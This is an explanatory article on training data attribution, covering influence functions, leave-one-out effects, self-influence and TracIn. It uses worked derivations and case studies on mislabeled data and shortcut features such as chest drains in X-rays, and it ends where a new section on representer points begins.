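# Influence functions and training-example explanations for finding shortcuts and mislabeled data

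## What a training-point explanation is and which faults it is meant to reveal

A training-point explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by listing the training examples that most influenced it. Methods for scoring those examples are called training data attribution. Researchers often recommend them for finding faults in data, such as wrong labels or patterns that a model should not have learned. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave an early demonstration with hospital records. They used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to train a model to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been.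 The model then misjudged many of the children in the test set.

A developer who saw only those errors would naturally start by reading the model's coefficients, the weights that a logistic regression gives its input variables. This did not help, because 14 of the 127 variables had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang next picked a random child whom the model had got wrong and computed an influence score for every patient in the training data, which estimates how much that patient's record had affected the error. The 4 children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The record of the child who had stayed out of hospital moved the model towards the right answer, and the other 3 moved it away. Koh and Liang then calculated how the error would respond to changes in those 4 records, and traced much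 of their influence to the "child" variable.

### The vocabulary

A training set is a collection of examples, each with an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, and a label, which is the answer recorded for that input. The model computes a prediction from an input using adjustable numbers called parameters. In the hospital model, these were little more than the coefficients; a large language model has billions of parameters.

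The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as the difference between prediction and label, though the usual formulas for classification rise steeply when a model is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the training set is low. Each step uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, a small step that lowers the loss on one will tend to lower it on the other too, and most scoring methods build on this.

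The query is the input whose prediction someone wants explained, here the misjudged child. Scores are usually computed from the loss on the query, so the query needs a label too. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that this label need not be the true one. A developer can use the model's wrong answer as the label and look for the training examples that support it. Retraining means running the whole training procedure again on an altered training set.

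### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct way to find out what one example did to one prediction is to take the example away, retrain, and compare. Write $z$ for the training example, $q$ for the query, $\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except $z$. The leave-one-out effect is then the change in the loss $L$ on the query:

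$$\text{LOO}(z, q) = L(q;\,\theta_{-z}) - L(q;\,\theta)$$

A positive value means that removing the example raises the loss, so the example was helpful. A negative value marks a harmful example, whose removal would improve the prediction. Statisticians have used this comparison on regression models since Cook and Weisberg's work around 1980. For language models, Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023) instead considers how the parameters, and through them the outputs, would change if a given sequence were added to the training set.

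Leaving out each of *n* training examples in turn requires *n* + 1 training runs, including one on the full data. This is tedious but possible for the hospital records, which need about 20,000 small regressions, but infeasible for a model that takes weeks to train.

Neural networks start from random parameters and go through their examples in random order, so two trainings on identical data produce somewhat different models. The effect of removing one example can easily be smaller than that variation. Averaging over repeated trainings reduces the uncertainty, but by the scaling that Hammoudeh and Lowd give, halving it takes about four times as many models. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) used GPT2-small, a language model tiny by current standards, with only 1,024 training sequences. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of 50 of those sequences, over 50 random starts, took 2,550 training runs.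 Measuring all 1,024 would have taken more than 51,000 runs.

Nearly everyone therefore approximates the leave-one-out effect. Influence functions, for instance, estimate it from gradients and the curvature of the loss, without retraining. It is also not settled that the leave-one-out effect is the right ideal. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists two criticisms from recent work, that the effect is very sensitive to the randomness of retraining and that it tends to miss what examples do as a group. Duplicates illustrate the second problem. If a training set holds two copies of the same photograph, each copy scores near zero, because the model still learns almost the same thing from the other when one is deleted. Deleting both might change the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of related examples is often larger than the sum of their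 separate effects.

### Wrong labels and shortcuts

A mislabeled example has the wrong recorded label. For instance, ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, contains a picture of a suspension bridge labeled "pier". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had earlier found errors in about 6% of the same labels, and in at least 3.3% on average across ten well-known datasets, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The 2021 figures are lower bounds because people checked only examples that an algorithm had flagged. Most of these counts cover test data, and the rate among training labels could differ, but ImageNet's training labels are also known to contain errors.

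A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A well-documented medical example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and that therefore appears in many X-rays of the condition. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model trained on a public X-ray collection. A radiologist on the research team reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, while 80% of the positive cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model therefore did worse on patients still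 waiting for treatment, who most need the diagnosis.

The overall AUC of 0.87 did not reveal this. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that test data from the same source as the training data contain the same coincidence, so a model that relies on it scores well on both. The experiments in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also tie the drain shortcut to a gap in performance between male and female patients, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. Newer models may rely on drains less. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on X-rays and medical reports, though they still saw signs of the shortcut in how the model's confidence changed from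 layer to layer.

Reviewers have to look for the two faults differently. A wrong label is a mismatch between one input and its label, so a reviewer who sees the bridge next to the word "pier" has all the evidence. Sometimes the reviewer needs to be an expert. Another ImageNet photograph was labeled as a Saharan viper but showed a sidewinder, which most people could not tell apart from the viper. Volkov and colleagues settled the matter only by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Even then, the fault is in one example, and correcting that example fixes it.

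A model can learn a shortcut from data in which no single example needs correcting. An X-ray with a drain and the label "pneumothorax" is correctly labeled, because it shows a real collapsed lung. The problem is that drains appear much more often with the disease than without it. To discover this from examples, a person has to see several together, notice a shared feature, suspect that it matters, and ideally compare them with cases that lack it. As with the duplicate photographs, the leave-one-out effect is poorly suited to finding the problem, because when hundreds of X-rays contain the same association, removing one leaves it intact.

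The fault in the hospital case is closer to a shortcut than to a labeling error. The records of the 4 children were correct, and the fault lay in the pattern they formed once the other 20 had been removed. It was unusually easy to find, since only four examples formed it and each had a large effect on its own. Koh and Liang had also planted it, so they knew what to look for in the scores.

Mislabeled data can also be hard to distinguish from a shortcut, because labeling mistakes are often systematic. Northcutt and colleagues note that a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled as a cheetah than as a CD player. If enough tigers are mislabeled this way, the errors form a pattern that a model will learn.

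### Saliency maps and nearest neighbours

A training-point explanation resembles a more familiar kind, the saliency map, which marks the parts of the query that mattered most to the prediction, usually as a heat map over an image. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) classes such maps as feature attribution, which does not consider the training data. On a chest X-ray, a saliency map might highlight a chest drain, but it could not show that many of the training images also contained drains.

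Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested such maps on both faults. For the shortcut, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The maps put weight on the background. For wrong labels, they flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from two models, one trained on it with the right label and the other with the wrong label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99. A reviewer would have little chance of spotting a wrong label from such a map, which is one reason to turn to the training examples instead.

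A query's nearest neighbours are the training examples most similar to it, by raw pixels or some other measure of distance, but they are not necessarily the ones that most affected the model. An example that the model already fits perfectly may look just like the query and have hardly influenced the prediction, while an unusual one with a high loss can have moved the parameters a great deal. In Koh and Liang's experiments, influence scores ranked some pictures of dogs among the training images that most helped an image network recognise a certain fish. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some of the harmful examples for a 7 were themselves 7s, written in a way that made the query look less like a 7 to the model. A list of neighbours is easier to read and may well help a person judge a prediction, but it is not evidence of what caused the prediction.

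### Three questions that need separate evidence

Retraining the model without the example and comparing the change in loss with the estimate tests whether the score is accurate.

An accurate influence score can still rank faulty data low. A perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect could give every drain X-ray a score near zero, because removing any one of them barely changes the model. Conversely, a crude score that rises with the loss may rank mislabeled examples high, because they tend to have high losses, while badly misestimating their effects. Examples can also be influential for reasons unrelated to the fault. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with a particular grammatical feature or fact from the training data of small language models, to confirm that the models had learned it there, and then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences high. The top examples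 were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature or fact.

Experiments often assume that a person who sees the examples will draw the right conclusion. When Koh and Liang used influence scores to repair a set of emails with flipped spam labels, they simulated an inspector who corrected every flipped label it reached. Real reviewers get tired, or lack the expertise to tell two snakes apart. When a model relies on a shortcut, someone who sees ten genuine collapsed lungs, all correctly labeled, may be reassured that the model learned from good cases. User studies have begun to test whether people draw the right conclusions, but there are few of them compared with papers on better scores. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no work on training data attribution that had involved users to find out what they needed. They interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning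 and surveyed 31 model developers, and found a general preference for explanations that use groups of training examples rather than single ones.

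## How influence functions estimate the effect of one training example

Removing a training example cuts its weight in the training loss to zero. An influence function gives the rate at which the trained parameters would change if that weight were adjusted slightly. Multiplying this rate by the example's full weight estimates the effect of removing it. Koh and Liang took the method from robust statistics, where it dates back to the 1970s, and made it practical for modern machine-learning models.

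### The derivation

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i;\,\theta)$$

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make $R$ as small as possible. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\theta_\epsilon$ be the parameters that minimise the new total:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z;\,\theta)$$

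Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Each example has weight $1/n$ in $R$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ is the same as removing $z$.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss further. The new parameters therefore satisfy

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This is true for every small $\epsilon$, so the left-hand side does not change as $\epsilon$ changes, and its derivative is zero as well. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

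$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z;\,\theta) = 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. It describes the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for the parameter change gives

$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss on $z$ gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian of the training loss converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply.

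The last step is the chain rule. The query's loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the movement of the parameters. Multiplying by $-1/n$, the change in weight that removes $z$, gives the estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$\text{LOO}(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q;\,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta)$$

As before, a positive value means the example is helpful and a negative value means it is harmful. Sign conventions vary between papers. Koh and Liang define influence by adding weight to $z$, which reverses the sign, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) does the same. In both papers, a positive influence on the loss marks a harmful example. Anthropic also adds weight to $z$ but measures the effect on the log-probability of the model's answer, which rises when the loss falls, so a positive score again means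 the example is helpful. Many papers also omit the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires $\theta$ to be a true minimum, since otherwise the gradient there is not zero. The loss must have second derivatives, and the training loss must be strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that $H$ has an inverse and retraining can end up in only one place. Finally, the change must be small enough that the initial rate of response holds until the example is fully removed.

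Logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters (regularisation) meets the first three conditions. Neural networks usually fail the first and third, because engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then have directions of zero curvature, which make it impossible to invert, or of negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards.

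The condition on second derivatives is easier to work around. Koh and Liang tried a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is two straight segments joined at a kink. The second derivative of this loss does not depend on how close an example is to the kink, so the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing an example. When they kept the trained model but rounded off the kink for the influence calculation, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

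The assumption of a small change can fail even in the simplest convex model, if one example matters enough.

### A worked example with three points

A simple example is the one-parameter model $y = \theta x$, a straight line through the origin with slope $\theta$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. The three training points are A at (1, 1), B at (2, 2) and C at (1, −1). A and B lie on the line with slope 1. C is mislabeled, and its label should be 1. The query is (1, 1).

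The best slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the $x^2$, which is 4/6, or 0.667. The Hessian of the average loss is the average of the $x^2$, which is 6/3, or 2. The gradient of the loss at any point is $(\theta x - y)\,x$. The query's gradient is −0.333, so increasing the slope would lower its loss, which is now 0.056.

For example, the estimate for C is one third of −0.333 × ½ × 1.667, or −0.093. The table compares the estimates with the actual results of deleting each point and refitting the line. Its last column relates to a second use of the formula, discussed later.

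| Training point | Gradient | Predicted change in query loss | Change after retraining | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | −0.333 | +0.019 | +0.024 | 0.056 |
| B (2, 2) | −1.333 | +0.074 | +0.444 | 0.889 |
| C (1, −1) | +1.667 | −0.093 | −0.056 | 1.389 |

All three estimates have the right sign. A and B have gradients with the same sign as the query's, so they move the slope in the direction that lowers the query's loss, and removing either one raises it. C's gradient has the opposite sign, so removing C lowers the query's loss.

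The formula badly underestimates the effect of removing B, which is actually six times the estimate. Without B, only A and C remain, and they cancel out exactly, so the slope falls to 0 and the query's loss rises to 0.5. The formula predicts that the slope will fall by 0.222, but it actually falls by 0.667. This happens because the formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, where B supplies four of the six units of $x^2$. Removing B therefore removes two thirds of the curvature, so the slope moves three times as far as the formula predicts.

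That accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of two comes from the curvature of the query's loss. The formula approximates this loss with a straight line, which rises by only 0.222 over a distance of 0.667, half the real increase. For C, the straight line overestimates the fall in loss. It predicts a fall of 0.093 from a loss of only 0.056, which would make the new loss negative, and a squared error cannot be negative.

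These errors change the ranking. C has the largest estimated effect on the query, positive or negative, but retraining shows that B's effect is eight times the size of C's.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the first of the two errors by multiplying each example's estimated parameter change by $1/(1-h)$. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example itself supplies. B has a leverage of 2/3, so its factor is 3, while A and C each have a leverage of 1/6 and a factor of 1.2. The corrected parameter changes are exact in this small model. In logistic regression they are still approximate, because the curvature also depends on the parameters' values, but the correction adds very little computing time.

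The rescaling matters most when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. With many more examples than parameters, or with strong regularisation, each example's leverage is small and the two estimates nearly agree. Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regressions to pictures, sounds and emails, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted. One dataset had more parameters than examples, with 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers. The ordinary estimates were typically too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the true changes. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added mislabeled copies of test images to a training set of trucks and cars, and the ordinary formula underestimated how much removing such a copy would change the prediction for the same image.

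### Self-influence

Using the training example itself as the query gives its self-influence:

$$\text{self-influence}(z) = \nabla L(z;\,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta)$$

With one parameter, an example's self-influence is its squared gradient divided by the Hessian, which is never negative when the loss is convex. Dividing it by $n$ estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if the model were trained without it. Since the calculation needs no test data, Koh and Liang used it to decide which emails to check first for wrong spam labels.

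Ranking examples by self-influence is meant to find wrong labels because a wrong label tends to contradict the other examples, so the model can fit it only by having seen it. In the worked example, C does rank first, with 1.389 against 0.889 for B, but only because of the error in the approximation. After real retraining, B's own loss rises by 1.778 and C's by only 0.611, so an exact calculation would have ranked B first, even though its label is correct. We can conclude little about real datasets from three points, but they do illustrate that high self-influence marks an example the rest of the data would not have predicted. This can happen because the label is wrong or because the example is unusual but correct.

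### Reading the formula for logistic regression

For logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, the model gives an example's recorded label the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The estimate then becomes

$$\text{LOO}(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\; y_q\, y \;\sigma(-y_q\,\theta^\top x_q)\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\; x_q^\top H^{-1} x$$

Without the two $\sigma$ terms and the inverse Hessian, this formula would do little more than compare the two inputs, with a sign showing whether their labels agree. Koh and Liang point to two ways it differs from such a comparison.

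The term $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label. It is 0.01 for a training example whose recorded label gets a probability of 99%, and 0.99 for one whose recorded label gets 1%. Other things being equal, the second example's score is 99 times as large. High-loss examples, which include many mislabeled ones, therefore get large scores.

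The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. In this model,

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(1-p_i)\;x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the label +1 for example $i$. The curvature is high in directions along which many inputs vary, especially inputs for which $p_i$ is near 1/2. An example whose gradient lies in such a direction has little effect on the parameters, because moving them that way would raise the loss on many other examples. Examples therefore get high influence scores when their gradients lie in directions along which few other inputs vary.

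This probably explains much of the hospital case, where almost nothing apart from the 4 children's records constrained the "child" coefficient. By contrast, many X-rays share a common shortcut such as the chest drain, so removing any one of them changes the model little.

Koh and Liang tested both terms on handwritten 1s and 7s by removing one term at a time. Without the loss term, many examples that the model already fitted well received scores that were too large. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7, and every training image of a 1 appeared harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and the labels alone determine the sign of the score. The harmful 7s mentioned earlier are therefore missed.

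### Computing the scores without inverting the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, it has a trillion entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry. The time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Computing the scores requires only the product of the inverse with the query's gradient, not the inverse itself. Koh and Liang compute this product, $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(q;\,\theta)$, once for each query. Each training example's score is then the dot product of $s$ with that example's gradient, divided by $n$. Computing $s$ is the hard part, and the work it takes does not grow with the number of examples scored.

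They find $s$ using Hessian-vector products. For any direction $v$, the vector $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. An algorithm that Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes $Hv$ exactly, in about the time of one gradient calculation and without constructing $H$.

The method of conjugate gradients is one way to compute $H^{-1}v$ from these products. It searches for the $t$ that minimises $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$, which is equal to $H^{-1}v$, and uses one Hessian-vector product at each step. An exact answer takes as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through the whole training set, which is slow when the set is large.

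Stochastic estimation avoids this by sampling. It rests on the series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which holds for any number $a$ between 0 and 2 and has an equivalent for matrices. The algorithm, known as LiSSA, starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - \tilde H)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tilde H$ is the Hessian of one randomly chosen example or a small batch. The loss must first be scaled down so that the series converges. In the worked example $H$ is 2, and the terms would alternate between 1 and −1 for ever. Multiplying the loss by ¼ brings the curvature down to ½, the series adds up to 2, and multiplying by ¼ again gives the correct inverse, ½. On 55,000 images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps each and got accurate results with fewer samples than there were images.

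LiSSA converges most slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In Zhu and Cangelosi's analysis, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and the flattest direction determines that factor. If the scaled curvature there is 0.001, the factor is 0.999, and it takes about 2,300 steps to reduce the error to a tenth. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, so this many steps would take far too much compute for a large language model.

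Damping limits how much flat directions amplify a gradient, and it also helps with Hessians that have no usable inverse. It adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by 1,000 without damping and by about 91 with $\lambda = 0.01$. Koh and Liang used that value for a small image network that had not finished training. However, damping also shrinks the estimated effect of examples that act mainly through flat directions, and choosing $\lambda$ is partly a matter of judgment.

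For neural networks, researchers usually also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature, so adding any amount of damping makes it invertible, and it is close to the Hessian when the model fits its training data well. Anthropic explains that, with both damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix, the formula approximates a local adjustment to the trained model that penalises moving far from its current parameters and predictions, rather than retraining to a new optimum. Researchers have to test by experiment how well either version matches actual retraining of a neural network.

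### Shortcuts for larger models

The oldest simplification is to treat every layer except the last as fixed. Koh and Liang did this with Inception v3, an image-recognition network, which turned their dog-and-fish classifier into a logistic regression on the network's features. The problem is then convex, and the Hessian is small enough to handle directly. Rubinstein and Hopkins used the same method in 2025 with up to 40,000 film reviews. The resulting scores explain only how the last layer came to use its features. They might show which X-rays led a classifier to associate chest drains with disease, but not which images led the network to learn to detect drains.

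A diagonal approximation keeps one number per parameter and ignores how parameters interact. Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, and attribution methods can use it to rescale gradients with little extra computation. This rescales by gradient size, which is only loosely related to curvature. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this rescaling to language models of up to 7 billion parameters, as part of a method that follows the whole course of training.

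**Kronecker-factored curvature.** K-FAC keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It first ignores curvature between different layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix. It then uses the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the inputs that the layer received and the gradient at its outputs. If the two were statistically independent, the layer's curvature would be a product of two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients:

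$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ have only a million entries each, and inverting them separately is enough to invert their product.

The independence assumption is false in general. An input that is rarely active may also rarely come with a large gradient, and K-FAC cannot represent that correlation. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, even if they are inaccurate, but measures the actual curvature along each of them. This takes another pass over the data.

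In 2023, EK-FAC let Anthropic compute influence scores for a model with 52 billion parameters; influence functions had previously been applied to models of at most 300 million. Anthropic fitted the approximation once per model and reused it for every query. To save computation, it covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers, which combine information from different words, as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests the effect of leaving out attention on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. The accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523, and the time per comparison fell by about a quarter. The loss in accuracy is about 15%, though the paper describes it as not substantial.

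Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each simplification worsens the attribution scores. They trained small networks on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting, and computed the linear datamodeling score. This is the rank correlation between the outputs that attribution scores predict for models trained on random subsets of the data and those models' actual outputs. The full Hessian generally did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its layer-by-layer version, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

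The step that lowered the score the most depended on how long the network had trained. In an eight-layer network after 10 passes through the data, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 72% of the total drop. After 1,000 passes, it caused 5%, while ignoring curvature between layers caused 47% and leaving out the eigenvalue correction caused 39%. The networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with GPT-2-type language models, saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC.

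Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models because it does not depend on thousands of noisy steps. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's directions are correct and that only its estimates of the curvature along them can be wrong. However, Hong and colleagues found that the directions also become less accurate as networks get deeper.

Even when the inverse takes little compute, influence functions require a gradient for every training example. Anthropic estimates that computing these gradients for a whole pre-training corpus would take as much compute per query as the original training. One remedy it used was to consider only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which misses any influential text that covers the same theme in different words. The other was to process many queries in one pass, storing each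 query's gradient in a compressed form. Even so, Anthropic searched only part of the corpus.

Random projection makes training gradients small enough to store on disk and reuse for later queries. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers, while keeping dot products between gradients roughly the same. Sindlinger and colleagues applied three methods to such lists, on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), though they scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. GradSim compares the compressed gradients without correcting for curvature. TrackStar estimates a curvature matrix from the compressed gradients, which needs one pass over the data. K-FAC fits its factors at full size and includes them in the projection. In a smaller check, compressed scores often ranked sentences quite differently from scores computed with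 Anthropic's batching of queries.

Sindlinger and colleagues also scale every gradient to the same length after the curvature correction, so that a few extreme examples do not dominate. This removes the extra weight that the original formula gives to high-loss examples. It also makes self-influence useless for finding wrong labels, because every example's self-influence is then 1. In their tests on facts, the scaling seemed to favour very short texts, such as a bare place name and date.

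The largest models used so far were in tests of speed. Liu and colleagues ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 GPUs, compressing both the inputs and the output gradients of each layer to 64 numbers. They scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 260,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what such a model is trained on.

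## TracIn, representer points and other ways to score training examples

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate what model training would have produced without a given example. TracIn instead uses the steps of training, adding up how much the query's loss fell each time training used the example. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* for deep networks, which rarely reach the exact minimum that the influence formula assumes.

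### TracIn

Suppose that step $t$ of training uses only the example $z$. With step size $\eta_t$, the new parameters are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta_t)$$

If the step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times this movement, so it falls by

$$L(q;\,\theta_t) - L(q;\,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\,\theta_t)$$

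TracIn sums these terms over every step that used $z$. As with the leave-one-out effect, a positive score means the example is helpful and a negative score means it is harmful.

We can check the approximation on the three-point model from the previous section. With the slope at 0, the query's loss is 0.5. One step of size 0.1 on A moves the slope to 0.1 and lowers the loss by 0.095, close to the formula's 0.1. A step on B moves the slope four times as far and lowers the loss by 0.32, compared with the formula's 0.4. Garima and colleagues made the same check on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss per step.

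If training used one example at a time, the exact reductions in the query's loss from each training example would add up to the total reduction in that loss over training. Real training averages the gradients of a whole batch. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that crediting the batch as a unit would not separate the examples that improved the prediction from those that made it worse. The approximate formula does separate them. Because the batch's gradient is an average, each example in a batch of $b$ is credited with $1/b$ of the dot product between its own gradient and the query's.

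Following every step would mean replaying the whole training run. The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that engineers save at intervals anyway:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q;\,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ checkpoints. The formula assumes that, between checkpoints, training visits each example once and the step size stays constant.

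This formula has no inverse Hessian. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software library for attribution, describes TracIn as replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and calls the single-checkpoint version Grad-Dot. This makes TracIn much simpler to compute, but the scores no longer account for the resistance of the other training points. The drawback is clearest when TracIn uses only the last layer's gradients, as Garima and colleagues did for their larger image networks. In many such networks the inputs to that layer are never negative, so with the usual classification loss, a training example that shares the query's label cannot get a negative score. Koh and Liang saw the same problem with handwritten 1s and 7s.

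TracIn also measures something different from the leave-one-out effect. For example, it credits both copies of a duplicated photograph, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage. However, it still credits an example for reducing the loss even if later training steps undid that reduction.

### Which checkpoints to use

The table applies the formula to the three points, with a step size of 0.1 and two checkpoints, one at the starting slope of 0 and one at the final slope of 0.667. The query is (1, 1), and C is the mislabeled point.

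| Training point | Score for the query | Self-score, start only | Self-score, end only | Self-score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.111 |
| B (2, 2) | 0.444 | 1.600 | 0.178 | 1.778 |
| C (1, −1) | −0.156 | 0.100 | 0.278 | 0.378 |

The scores for the query have the right signs, and B correctly ranks as the most important point. For finding the wrong label, using both checkpoints ranks B far above C, while using only the last checkpoint would have ranked C first.

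At a slope of 0, the model predicts 0 for everything, so each gradient depends only on how large the example's numbers are. A and C tie, even though one of them is mislabeled, and B dominates because its numbers are large. A gradient can indicate that an example conflicts with the other points only after the model has learned something from them.

The last checkpoint is not necessarily the best one to use. C's gradient stays large because a line with one slope cannot fit both A and C, but a large network can memorise its wrong labels. When Garima and colleagues mislabeled 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, their network still reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set. By then most gradients are tiny, including those of the mislabeled examples. Garima and colleagues therefore advise sampling checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, not during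 the unstable start or after convergence. On handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step TracIn scores better than the last one did.

Different checkpoints also revealed different errors. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint ranked more of the mislabeled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more of the mislabeled trucks there, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Using a single checkpoint could therefore make one class look cleaner than it is. How the checkpoints are weighted seems to matter less, since equal weights produced similar results.

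### Representer points

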